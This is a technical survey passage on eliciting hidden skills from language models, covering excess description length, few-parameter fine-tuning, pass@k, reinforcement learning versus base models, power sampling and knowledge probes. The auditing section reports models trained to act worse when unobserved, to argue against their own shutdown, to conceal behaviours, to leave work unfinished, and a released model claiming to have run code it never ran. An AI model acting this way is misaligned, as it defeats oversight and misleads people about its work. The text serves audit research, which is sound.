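| Fine-tuning all weights on good answers | Weights and demonstrations | Locked: 28%, 18%. Circuit-broken: 58%, 29% | Only fine-tuning recovered circuit-broken code | Results vary between runs, and unlocked models can improve too |

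## Telling elicitation from teaching by how little training is needed

Fine-tuning can recover skills that prompts and steering miss, but it can also teach new ones. The locked model Oak, for example, gained more from a single demonstration than from its password, and nobody could tell from the final score whether the extra points came from hidden skill or new learning. An evaluator of a released model has even less evidence, because there is no password to compare against, only a low score before fine-tuning and a higher one after it.

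Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why the difference between elicitation and teaching matters for safety. If a dangerous skill is latent, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If the model lacks the skill, teaching it takes more of both, and the amount is easier to predict. They propose measuring how much the model has to learn before its score rises. A model that already has a skill should need very little new information to show it, much as a person who knows French needs only a hint to start speaking it rather than years of lessons.

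### Training a handful of numbers

Training only a few of a model's parameters (adjustable numbers, such as the weights) limits what the training can teach. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren, Somani and colleagues (2025) trained a few randomly chosen parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning. If a model scores 20% before full fine-tuning and 80% after, training only a few parameters and reaching 50% closes half the gap.

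Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason at length. The counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer.

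These results are what one would expect if the model already had the skills, but the gap doesn't measure hidden skill alone, because full fine-tuning sets its upper end and can also teach new skills. Such learning may be why closing the last part of the gap takes so many more parameters. A small number of trained parameters points to elicitation only if a model that lacks the skill needs far more to reach the same score.

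Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the count lower with reinforcement learning. Their starting point was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to fine-tune cheaply. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. Each table of weights gets a correction made by multiplying two narrow tables, and the adapter's rank is how narrow they are. Even at rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for an eight-billion-weight Llama model has about three million numbers. The new method, TinyLoRA, adds this correction to a weight table $W$:

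$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}$$

The tables $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W$ and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. Each $P_i$ is a small table of random numbers, fixed before training. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, and many layers can share them, so the total count of trained numbers can be as low as one.

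Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They report that the model scored 76% before training, 91% after reinforcement learning with 13 trainable parameters, and 95% with 120. Training on worked solutions raised the score less, to 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

Thirteen parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, about as much as 26 characters of plain text. A method for solving word problems could hardly fit in that space, so training must mostly have selected something the network could already do. Morris and colleagues suggest that the network already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions.

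The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, though. The results table lists the same untrained model at 88.2%, a figure taken from another paper, and a smaller Qwen model at 76.0%. If the two baselines for this model reflect different prompts or scoring, the change of set-up alone accounts for 12 of the 15 points that the 13 parameters added. The results on harder tests are more convincing. In a separate run on difficult problems, the average over six mathematics benchmarks (including GSM8K) rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so training 196 parameters produced 87% of its gain.

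Parameter counts do not carry over well from one experiment to another. In TinyLoRA a single number can shift every layer at once, whereas in the 2025 experiments each was one randomly chosen parameter. The training method matters too. Morris and colleagues find that training on worked solutions takes updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does to reach the same performance. Their explanation is that a worked solution contains a great deal of wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right, and the model cannot tell which parts matter. Rewards for four attempts at a problem carry at most four bits, all of them about success. (Whether reinforcement learning can also add skills is disputed.)

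Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the low number of trained parameters shows that the model had already stored something useful, but this could equally be memory of similar problems or a general ability to reason. All of these tests were in mathematics.

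Papers in this area use the word "small" loosely. Ward, Riechers and Shai report that a rank-1 adapter on the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 recovers 73% to 90% of the benchmark performance of full fine-tuning for reasoning. The adapter is tiny relative to the model, but an ordinary rank-1 adapter still has millions of weights, enough to hold a good deal of new material.

### Counting bits

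*Excess description length* (EDL) measures, in bits, how much a model learns, regardless of the number of parameters. It is calculated from the model's loss on a label, which is the correct answer to a training question. If the model gave the correct answer a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 93% gives about 0.1 bits.

The loss also measures the length of a message. Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, the same training program and the same questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so the more probable an answer is under the model, the fewer bits it takes to send. After each answer, both train their copies on it. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice without her having sent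 him any weights.

Some of the bits she sent have made the model better at predicting new answers. The rest went on details that the final model still could not have predicted. To separate them, subtract what the final model would need for the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, and $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights just before the model trains on that answer. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on unseen questions. Training may go through the data many times, but the sum includes only the first pass.

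Suppose two models each train on ten labels, and both finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first has a loss of 1 bit on the first label and 0.1 on each of the other nine:

$$(1 + 9 \times 0.1) - 10 \times 0.1 = 0.9 \text{ bits}$$

The second improves evenly, with losses of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1:

$$(1.0 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.1) - 10 \times 0.1 = 5.5 - 1 = 4.5 \text{ bits}$$

Both models start and end with the same scores, so comparing scores before and after training would not distinguish them. The EDL distinguishes them because the second model had to absorb five times as much information.

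Memorising the training set does not raise the EDL. If the answers are coin flips, each takes about 1 bit to encode during the first pass, and each new answer still takes about 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL is close to zero however long the training lasts.

A single example can still greatly change how a model answers. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are correct in some sense. One demonstration shows which kind of answer the tester wants, and the model can then give that kind of answer for every other sum. One example can add no more to the EDL than the number of bits needed to encode its label, which is 2 for a four-option question if the model starts with no preference. This fits the results of Greenblatt and colleagues, whose locked models often needed one demonstration for long answers and hundreds for multiple-choice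 questions.

Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation and teaching to differ as the training set grows. In elicitation, the model absorbs nearly all the information from the first few examples, so the EDL per example falls steadily as more are added. The first model in the example above absorbed 0.9 bits from ten labels, or 0.09 bits per label. With a hundred labels and the same quick start, it would still absorb 0.9 bits, or 0.009 per label.

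When training teaches a model a new skill, the EDL per example can rise at first. After only three examples, the model's loss on new questions is nearly as high as it was on those examples, so it has learned little that generalises. Later examples add more because they complete a set. Suppose a task draws on ten separate facts and each example shows one at random. A model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten. As it approaches that number, its test loss falls and the EDL rises, and further examples beyond that add little.

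### Models with and without the skill

*Bits That Count*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that when a model already has a skill, a few bits of information, often from one example, can bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a skill it lacks takes orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. According to the paper, controlled experiments show that what the model knew beforehand causes this difference.

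Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments that include such a control. Before training a model on a task it would otherwise have had to be taught, the researchers taught it a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. The task then behaved like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two unrelated models, because the researchers changed what the model knew and saw the required information change as a result. Randomly shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts. The experiments covered Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which is named after a collection of very simple children's stories and presumably knew little arithmetic.

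Pre-taught skills, like those in the locked models, were added on purpose shortly before the test and are probably easy to reach. It may take more training to bring out a skill that a released model pieced together from scattered text in its pretraining, so eliciting such a skill and teaching it could differ less in how much training they need.

A small adapter falls behind full fine-tuning when it has to absorb too much information for its size. In the experiments, this happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these values. The values imply that parameter counts understate the difference between the two kinds of learning. For example, an adapter would need 200 parameters to elicit a skill that takes 10 bits at 0.05 bits per parameter, and 10,000 parameters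 to teach a skill that takes 10,000 bits at 1 bit per parameter. Teaching would then take 1,000 times as much information but only 50 times as many parameters.

Teaching can look like elicitation when the model is also learning the format of an answer, such as beginning with "The answer is". A model learns a format from few examples and applies it to new questions, so the EDL per example can fall early on. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

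A skill can also appear to need little training because few of the test questions use it. If a new rule saves 1 bit on each question it applies to, but applies to only 5% of the test questions, it improves the average loss by 0.05 bits. An evaluator who included only a few questions about a dangerous technique in a broad chemistry test would get a low EDL even if the model had learned the technique from scratch.

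The EDL also depends on the training procedure. A different learning rate changes both the losses during training and the final loss, and training for too long can worsen the final model so much that the EDL turns negative. Because the EDL reflects the model, the data and the training procedure together, comparisons make sense only when the procedure stays the same. The theory so far covers only training on labelled examples, so it gives no value for the reinforcement learning runs with 13 parameters.

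### From skills to behaviours

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to things a model can do but seldom does. An auditor may worry that a model flatters users or resists shutdown only in situations the auditor has not thought of. If the model already does this in some situations, a little training on blatant examples should make it do so in many others.

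The method trains a random fraction $p$ of the parameters, usually for 100 steps. Another language model then scores how strongly the answers to new prompts show the behaviour. The score $e$ is divided by the score from the same training with nothing held back:

$$R = \frac{e(M_{T,p},\, D)}{e(M_{T,1},\, D)}$$

Here $M$ is the model, $D$ is the set of examples and $T$ is the number of steps. If unrestricted training brings the behaviour to 80 on the judge's scale and training only 5% of the parameters brings it to 60, $R$ is 0.75. This value means little until the auditor compares it with $R$ for a similar model without the behaviour, or for the same model trained on behaviours it is not thought to have.

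Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One left out obvious dangers, for example, and another argued against its own shutdown. Each had a matching control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of attack, including prefilled answers, drew the bad behaviour from both groups at rates too similar to tell them apart. When the researchers then trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, every misbehaving model picked up its bad behaviour faster than its control did.

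When Kane and colleagues removed the controls and trained each of the five models on all five behaviours, the method identified the right behaviour for four of the models. It failed on a model that had been trained to be lazy and leave lists of tasks unfinished. Training 5% of the parameters did not bring out this laziness, although the model certainly had the tendency. Kane and colleagues suspect that the list format made this behaviour harder to learn than the others, which were all in prose.

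The researchers also tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models that others had given hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess. Their own training examples were related to each model's hidden behaviour but did not show it directly. For a model made sceptical of AI legislation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and urging rapid deployment. The method separated all seven models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter was trained. The researchers had selected favourable cases, in which the hidden behaviour was clearly different from the original model's behaviour.

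The most realistic test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model. A large automated search by Transluce, an AI research organisation, had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters recovered 0.64 of the fabricated code execution and 0.00 of each of the other two behaviours. Training all the adapter's parameters removed the difference.

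The result agrees with the prompt search, but the controls allow another explanation. Developers have good reason to train a model against abuse and drug recommendations, and that training might slow learning in the opposite direction. Claiming to have run code is much closer to what a helpful assistant usually writes. The 0.00 could therefore reflect earlier training against the behavior as well as the absence of any tendency toward it.

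Tests on Gemma 3, a Google model that tends to express distress after several turns of conversation, partly avoid this problem. The control behaviours were answering in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, which nobody is likely to have trained the model to avoid. Gemma learned to express distress with 5% of the adapter and needed at least 25% for the other two. But in a comparison with two other models, Kane and colleagues report that Gemma needed 15% to 25% to recover the distress. So there is no fixed percentage below which a behaviour counts as hidden, and the method depends on comparing the behaviour with the controls. Even 5% of a rank-16 adapter on an eight-billion-weight model is more than two million numbers.

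Kane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and they give no rates for false alarms or missed behaviours. An auditor needs examples of a behaviour to test for it, so the method cannot find behaviours that nobody has thought to look for. The auditor also cannot tell from a positive result which situations trigger the behaviour.

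### Cheap new skills and costly old ones

A model whose score rises after very little training may still have learned something new, even if it was something small. If a tester invents a rule that the answer is "yes" for red objects and "no" for blue ones, a model could learn it from a couple of examples without having known it before. Taylor and colleagues found a real case in noughts and crosses, where the opponent was so predictable that unlocked models only had to repeat the demonstrated moves. Testing against new opponents would have revealed this, but a test against the same opponent could show only that the score rose a lot after little training.

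The amount of training needed to produce a skill should be compared with a reference point, ideally the amount that a model known to lack the skill needs for the same task. A broad skill such as solving competition mathematics takes more than a few hundred bits of information to learn, so if training that supplies only that much produces the skill, this is good evidence that the model already had most of it. A short recipe or a single trick may take only a few hundred bits to learn from scratch, so the same result would not show whether the model already knew it. An evaluator worried about misuse may not need to settle the question, since a skill that anyone with the weights can add in an afternoon is about as dangerous as one the model already had.

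Some skills are partly present in a model before fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tune earlier models to predict skills that appear under prompting only in later ones. The earlier models presumably had some, but not all, of what those skills require. The pre-teaching experiments suggest the same thing, since learning to multiply made a related task much easier to learn but did not fully teach it. A measure in bits can place such cases on a scale, but researchers still have to choose where on it elicitation ends and teaching begins.

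A need for extensive training is also ambiguous, because a skill can be present but hard to elicit. The lazy Qwen model had a tendency that training 5% of its parameters did not bring out. Among locked models, Hofstätter and colleagues found that circuit-breaking made skills harder to elicit than an ordinary password lock did, and two locked versions of Mistral did worse after full fine-tuning than with a few worked examples in the prompt. A tester who took slow learning as proof of absence would have wrongly concluded that all of these models lacked the skill or tendency, though it was known to be there. Comparing the EDL of unlocking a circuit-broken model with that of teaching the same task to a model that never had the skill would show how close suppression can bring the training needed to recover an old skill to that needed to learn a new one.

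## Released language models: skills and knowledge that plain questions do not bring out

The usual sign of a hidden skill in an ordinary released model is a higher score when testers change how they prompt it, sample from it or train it. Nobody hid the skill on purpose, and no password will reveal it. The first large gains in score came from changing the prompt.

### Asking for the working

Early language models did badly on arithmetic word problems when they had to give the answer at once. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems in the prompt and wrote out the steps of each solution. Google's PaLM then solved 57% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) gave no examples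 but added "Let's think step by step" to the question, and a version of GPT-3 went from 18% to 79% on a set of arithmetic problems. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) used BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. With worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of them.

Because the weights stayed the same and "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, GPT-3 already had, under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a skill that the plain question did not bring out. Writing out the steps helps because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. When the working comes before the answer, the network can use earlier results that are now part of the text, instead of having to solve the whole problem within one token's computation.

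Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 write out long reasoning without being asked to. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method became central partly because software can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks. If careful reasoning leads to more correct answers, rewarding correct answers trains the model to reason carefully.

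In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how reinforcement learning changed Qwen3-4B-Base, a *base model*, meaning a text predictor that has not been fine-tuned. After training, its answers to competition problems averaged about 6,500 tokens, twice as long as before, and contained the word "Wait" about 5.7 times each, up from 0.3. Models trained this way already think step by step without being told to, so the gap between plain questions and step-by-step prompts has largely closed.

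Base models still have skills that plain questions do not bring out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report, finds that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raise base models' scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On harder problems, the developers omit the examples, which can limit how long the model reasons, and instead sample many answers to each problem.

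### Many attempts at one problem

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem once and solve it the next time. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. A tester could draw exactly $k$ answers and look for a correct one, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a steadier estimate. They draw a larger number of answers, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ answers would include at least one of them:

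$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 100 answers are correct, the fraction is 98/100 for $k = 1$, so pass@1 is 2%. For $k = 50$ it is

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{100 \times 99} \approx 25\%$$

and pass@50 is about 75%. The estimate for a single problem is still rough. Two successes in 100 could come from a true success rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%, which would put pass@50 between 11% and 97%. Averaging over hundreds of problems removes much of this error.

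Guessing is harder to deal with. Ten blind guesses at a four-choice question include the right answer with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, so a high pass@10 on such a test is almost no evidence of skill. Numerical answers can also be guessed. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. Programming problems are a better test because a guessed program will hardly ever pass all the checks.

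A model may not possess a capability even if its success on a task was not luck, because possession requires that it do well across the task under some reasonable prompt. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts does not do well on it. The low success rate matters less to users who have software that recognises a correct program, since they can discard the 999 failures and lose only time and computing power. Without such a check, users cannot tell which of the 1,000 answers to use.

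### The base model at large k

Researchers use pass@k in a dispute about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a way of training reasoning models in which software marks several answers to each problem as right or wrong. Some think this training mostly brings out solutions that the base model could already find, while others think it can also teach new ones.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base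 model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was the same for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

A trained model can outscore its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, yet solve fewer problems when each gets many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, and training raises that chance to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, the trained model still solves only half of the problems, while the base model solves 99%. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that after training, more problems had success rates near 100% and more had a rate of zero. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26% to 43% while pass@256 fell.

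The researchers also checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' working on the hardest problems they had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6. The AIME sample is too small to be strong evidence against lucky guessing. Luck may also favour the base model there, because its guesses vary more and so are more likely to include the right number by chance. The programming results are better evidence, since both models' code had to pass the same software tests.

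Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. As further evidence, they found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

They also tested *distillation*, in which a model learns from long solutions written by a stronger model. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every value of $k$, which shows that pass@k can detect a new skill when training adds one.

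### Rewards that carry no information

If training mainly brings out skills a model already has, it might work even when the rewards carry little information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from what was already in the model or from the training procedure.

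Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a safety limit in GRPO, the training method they used. GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average and limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can rise by at most 11%, to 100%, so the limit never blocks a rise but does block a large fall. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the falls for likely tokens. Over many updates, habits that were already common become more common. One such habit in this model was reasoning in the form of computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to more than 90%.

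The same model also improves without being taught anything. Shao's team report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt beat the model's default prompt by 19.4% on MATH-500. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the model's score from 49.6% to 69.0% just by making the choice of tokens less random. Training with correct rewards raised it to 78.5% in their tests, so changing the sampling alone produced about two thirds of the apparent gain from training.

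These results do not carry over well to other models. Shao and colleagues report that random rewards often fail to help Llama3 and OLMo2, and they warn against generalising from Qwen. One proposed explanation is that the test problems were already in Qwen models' training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to this contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with uninformative rewards activates memorised answers. The second paper, however, treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes the gain came from memory, so the paper's tests of the network cannot show on their own that the answers had leaked.

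*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studied random rewards, using training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. They found that the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Clean training data make memorization a less likely explanation, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

Under either explanation, random rewards brought out something the model already had, but memorized answers would not help it solve a previously unpublished problem.

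### Matching the trained model without training

Karan and Du asked whether sampling alone could get the trained model's score out of the base model. If training only makes likely answers likelier, software can do the same directly. It can raise the probability $p(x)$ of each complete answer to a power and sample in proportion to the result:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p(x)^{\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 4, so an answer twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. The usual way to make a model less random, lowering its *temperature*, applies the power to one token at a time, which can give a different result. For example, a model might start a solution with step A 40% of the time and always finish it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with step B and then splits evenly between two endings. The solution through A is the most probable, at 40% against 30%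 for each of the others. Applying the power of 4 to whole solutions selects it 61% of the time. Applying it to the first step alone selects A only 16% of the time, because it doesn't account for B's probability being split between two endings.

Karan and Du approximate this *power sampling* because nobody can list every possible answer. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier point, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version at random, with odds that favour more probable text. After ten attempts, it moves to the next block. On MATH-500, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

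With power sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 74.8% on MATH-500, close to the 78.5% it reached after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.6%, compared with 74.0% after reinforcement learning. On programming problems, power sampling beat reinforcement learning, which had used only mathematics problems. Karan and Du also report large gains over reinforcement learning on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, but the bar was low because reinforcement learning had barely changed that model's mathematics score and had lowered its programming score from 21% to 13%. Phi-3.5-mini had also already been instruction-trained, so it was not a pure base model.

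Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on newer models and found a much smaller effect. The table gives their MATH-500 scores with one attempt per problem. The "Borrowed tokens" column refers to a method explained below.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Borrowed tokens | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76% | 79% | 88% | 89% |
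| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 50% | 58% | 59% |

The effect was smaller partly because power sampling was compared with ordinary sampling that already used a low temperature, which had accounted for most of the gain in Karan and Du's tests. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. With the 4-billion-weight model, 22% of power-sampled answers never reached a final result, compared with 12% under ordinary sampling, and more of them ended in repetition. Making likely answers more likely therefore explains part of reinforcement learning's effect on easier problems, but little of its effect on these harder ones.

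Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the base model was missing by substituting some of the trained model's tokens into its output. Both models process the same text. Where they favour different next tokens, the software uses the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it samples from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The first substituted token was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other substitutions, raised its score to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training.

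One word cannot teach competition mathematics, so the 35% score is good evidence of a hidden skill. The borrowed-token results are less clear evidence, because the trained model chose roughly 250 of the approximately 6,200 tokens in an average answer, and some of those choices may contain exactly what the base model lacked. The score reached only 14.7% when the software used the base model's own most probable token at the same places, so it matters that the choices came from the trained model.

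Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, give the base model a narrower kind of help. They sorted sentences from the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and fitted a steering vector in the base model for each type. During a test, the trained model runs alongside the base model and determines which vector to apply where the two favour different tokens, but the base model still writes the text.

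Steering four Qwen2.5 base models closed an average of 76% of the gap between their scores and those of versions trained by reinforcement learning, across three sets of mathematics problems. The steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. It raised the largest base model's score on GSM8K from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained version. On the harder sets, steering closed only about half of the gap for the two larger models.

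Controls on the second-smallest and largest of these models support the method. Choosing the type of vector at random cut the recovery from 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random vectors made the models perform worse than they did without steering. For models trained by distillation, steering recovered only 11% on average. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

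That conclusion rests on a narrow set of models. All four models trained purely by reinforcement learning belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The only Llama model was distilled, and steering recovered essentially nothing from it, so the study does not show whether the reinforcement learning result holds for Llama. The trained model also decides when to steer. The base model can evidently carry out many of the steps once something else chooses them, but that does not mean any prompt would let it solve the problem alone. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that weak steering vectors could also explain the low recovery for distilled models.

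### Problems the base model almost never solves

To show that reinforcement learning can add skills, researchers need to find problems that the trained model solves and the base model does not, even after many attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained ProRL, a small Qwen-based model, by reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, and argue that this expands what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by a different group, reports pass@k for ProRL and the model it started from on several kinds of puzzle.

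Some of the results support the view that training only brings out skills the base model already had. One example is graph colouring, where the model must colour a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. ProRL solved every problem in the standard set on its first attempt. The base model solved 14% on its first attempt and all of them within 64 attempts. On a harder set, the base model needed 2,048 attempts to solve every problem, while ProRL needed two.

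The result was different on a set whose name indicates graphs with 20 points. ProRL solved 88% of these problems on its first attempt and 98% within two. The base model solved almost none on its first attempt and only 0.1% within four, although it had solved 10% on its first attempt on what appear to be graphs with 15 points. If colouring a graph were a series of independent choices, one per point, that 10% would mean getting each choice right 86% of the time, which would give a success rate of about 5% on 20 points. The actual rate is far lower, so the additional points alone do not explain the failure. Four attempts are too few to show that the base model could never solve these graphs, but ProRL clearly gained more on this set than on the others.

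This seems to conflict with the exploration problem, since rewards can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. A model can get around this limit by starting on problems it sometimes solves, improving on those, and then occasionally solving slightly harder ones. Training that moves from easier to harder problems is called a curriculum, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's.

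*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a view that fits both sets of results, in which reinforcement learning makes the base model more reliable where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour where it is close to succeeding. The survey also cites the argument that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model because it never introduces tokens to which the base model gives no probability. This is a weak limit, because a base model gives some probability to almost any text. Yue and colleagues similarly point out that even randomly drawn tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, given enough draws.

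Whether a skill counts as new depends partly on how many attempts one allows. A success rate of one in a million and a rate of zero will almost always look the same in 1,000 samples. They are also the same for most practical purposes, since hardly anyone can run a million attempts at every problem. Sampling can take a lot of computation even when the model already has the skill. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base solved 83% of MATH-500 problems with 16 attempts at each, slightly fewer than the trained version solved with one. The training therefore helps people with limited computing power a good deal, whether or not it taught the model anything.

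### Facts a model can recognise but does not state

The models in these studies at least produced a correct answer now and then. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model never states but still contains in some usable form. They count a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it scores correct answers above wrong ones. For a question with several candidate answers, they compare every correct candidate with every wrong one:

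$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

Gekhman and colleagues used both external and internal scores. The external scores were the probability that the model generates the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "correct" when asked to judge the answer. The internal score came from a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether the answer is correct. Training the probe does not change the model's weights. If the probe gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

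One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and the correct "Volvo Buses" almost none. The example includes two correct answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, asking the model to judge each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

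The experiments covered three models with seven to nine billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Another language model graded 1,000 sampled answers to each question. The probe gave a higher $K$ than any external score for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method, so these models recognise more correct answers than they are likely to write.

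In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% of all questions when they counted only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain these results. For the questions about spouses, the counts in their appendix imply more than 200 different candidate answers per question, so a random ranking would put the correct one first less than 1% of the time.

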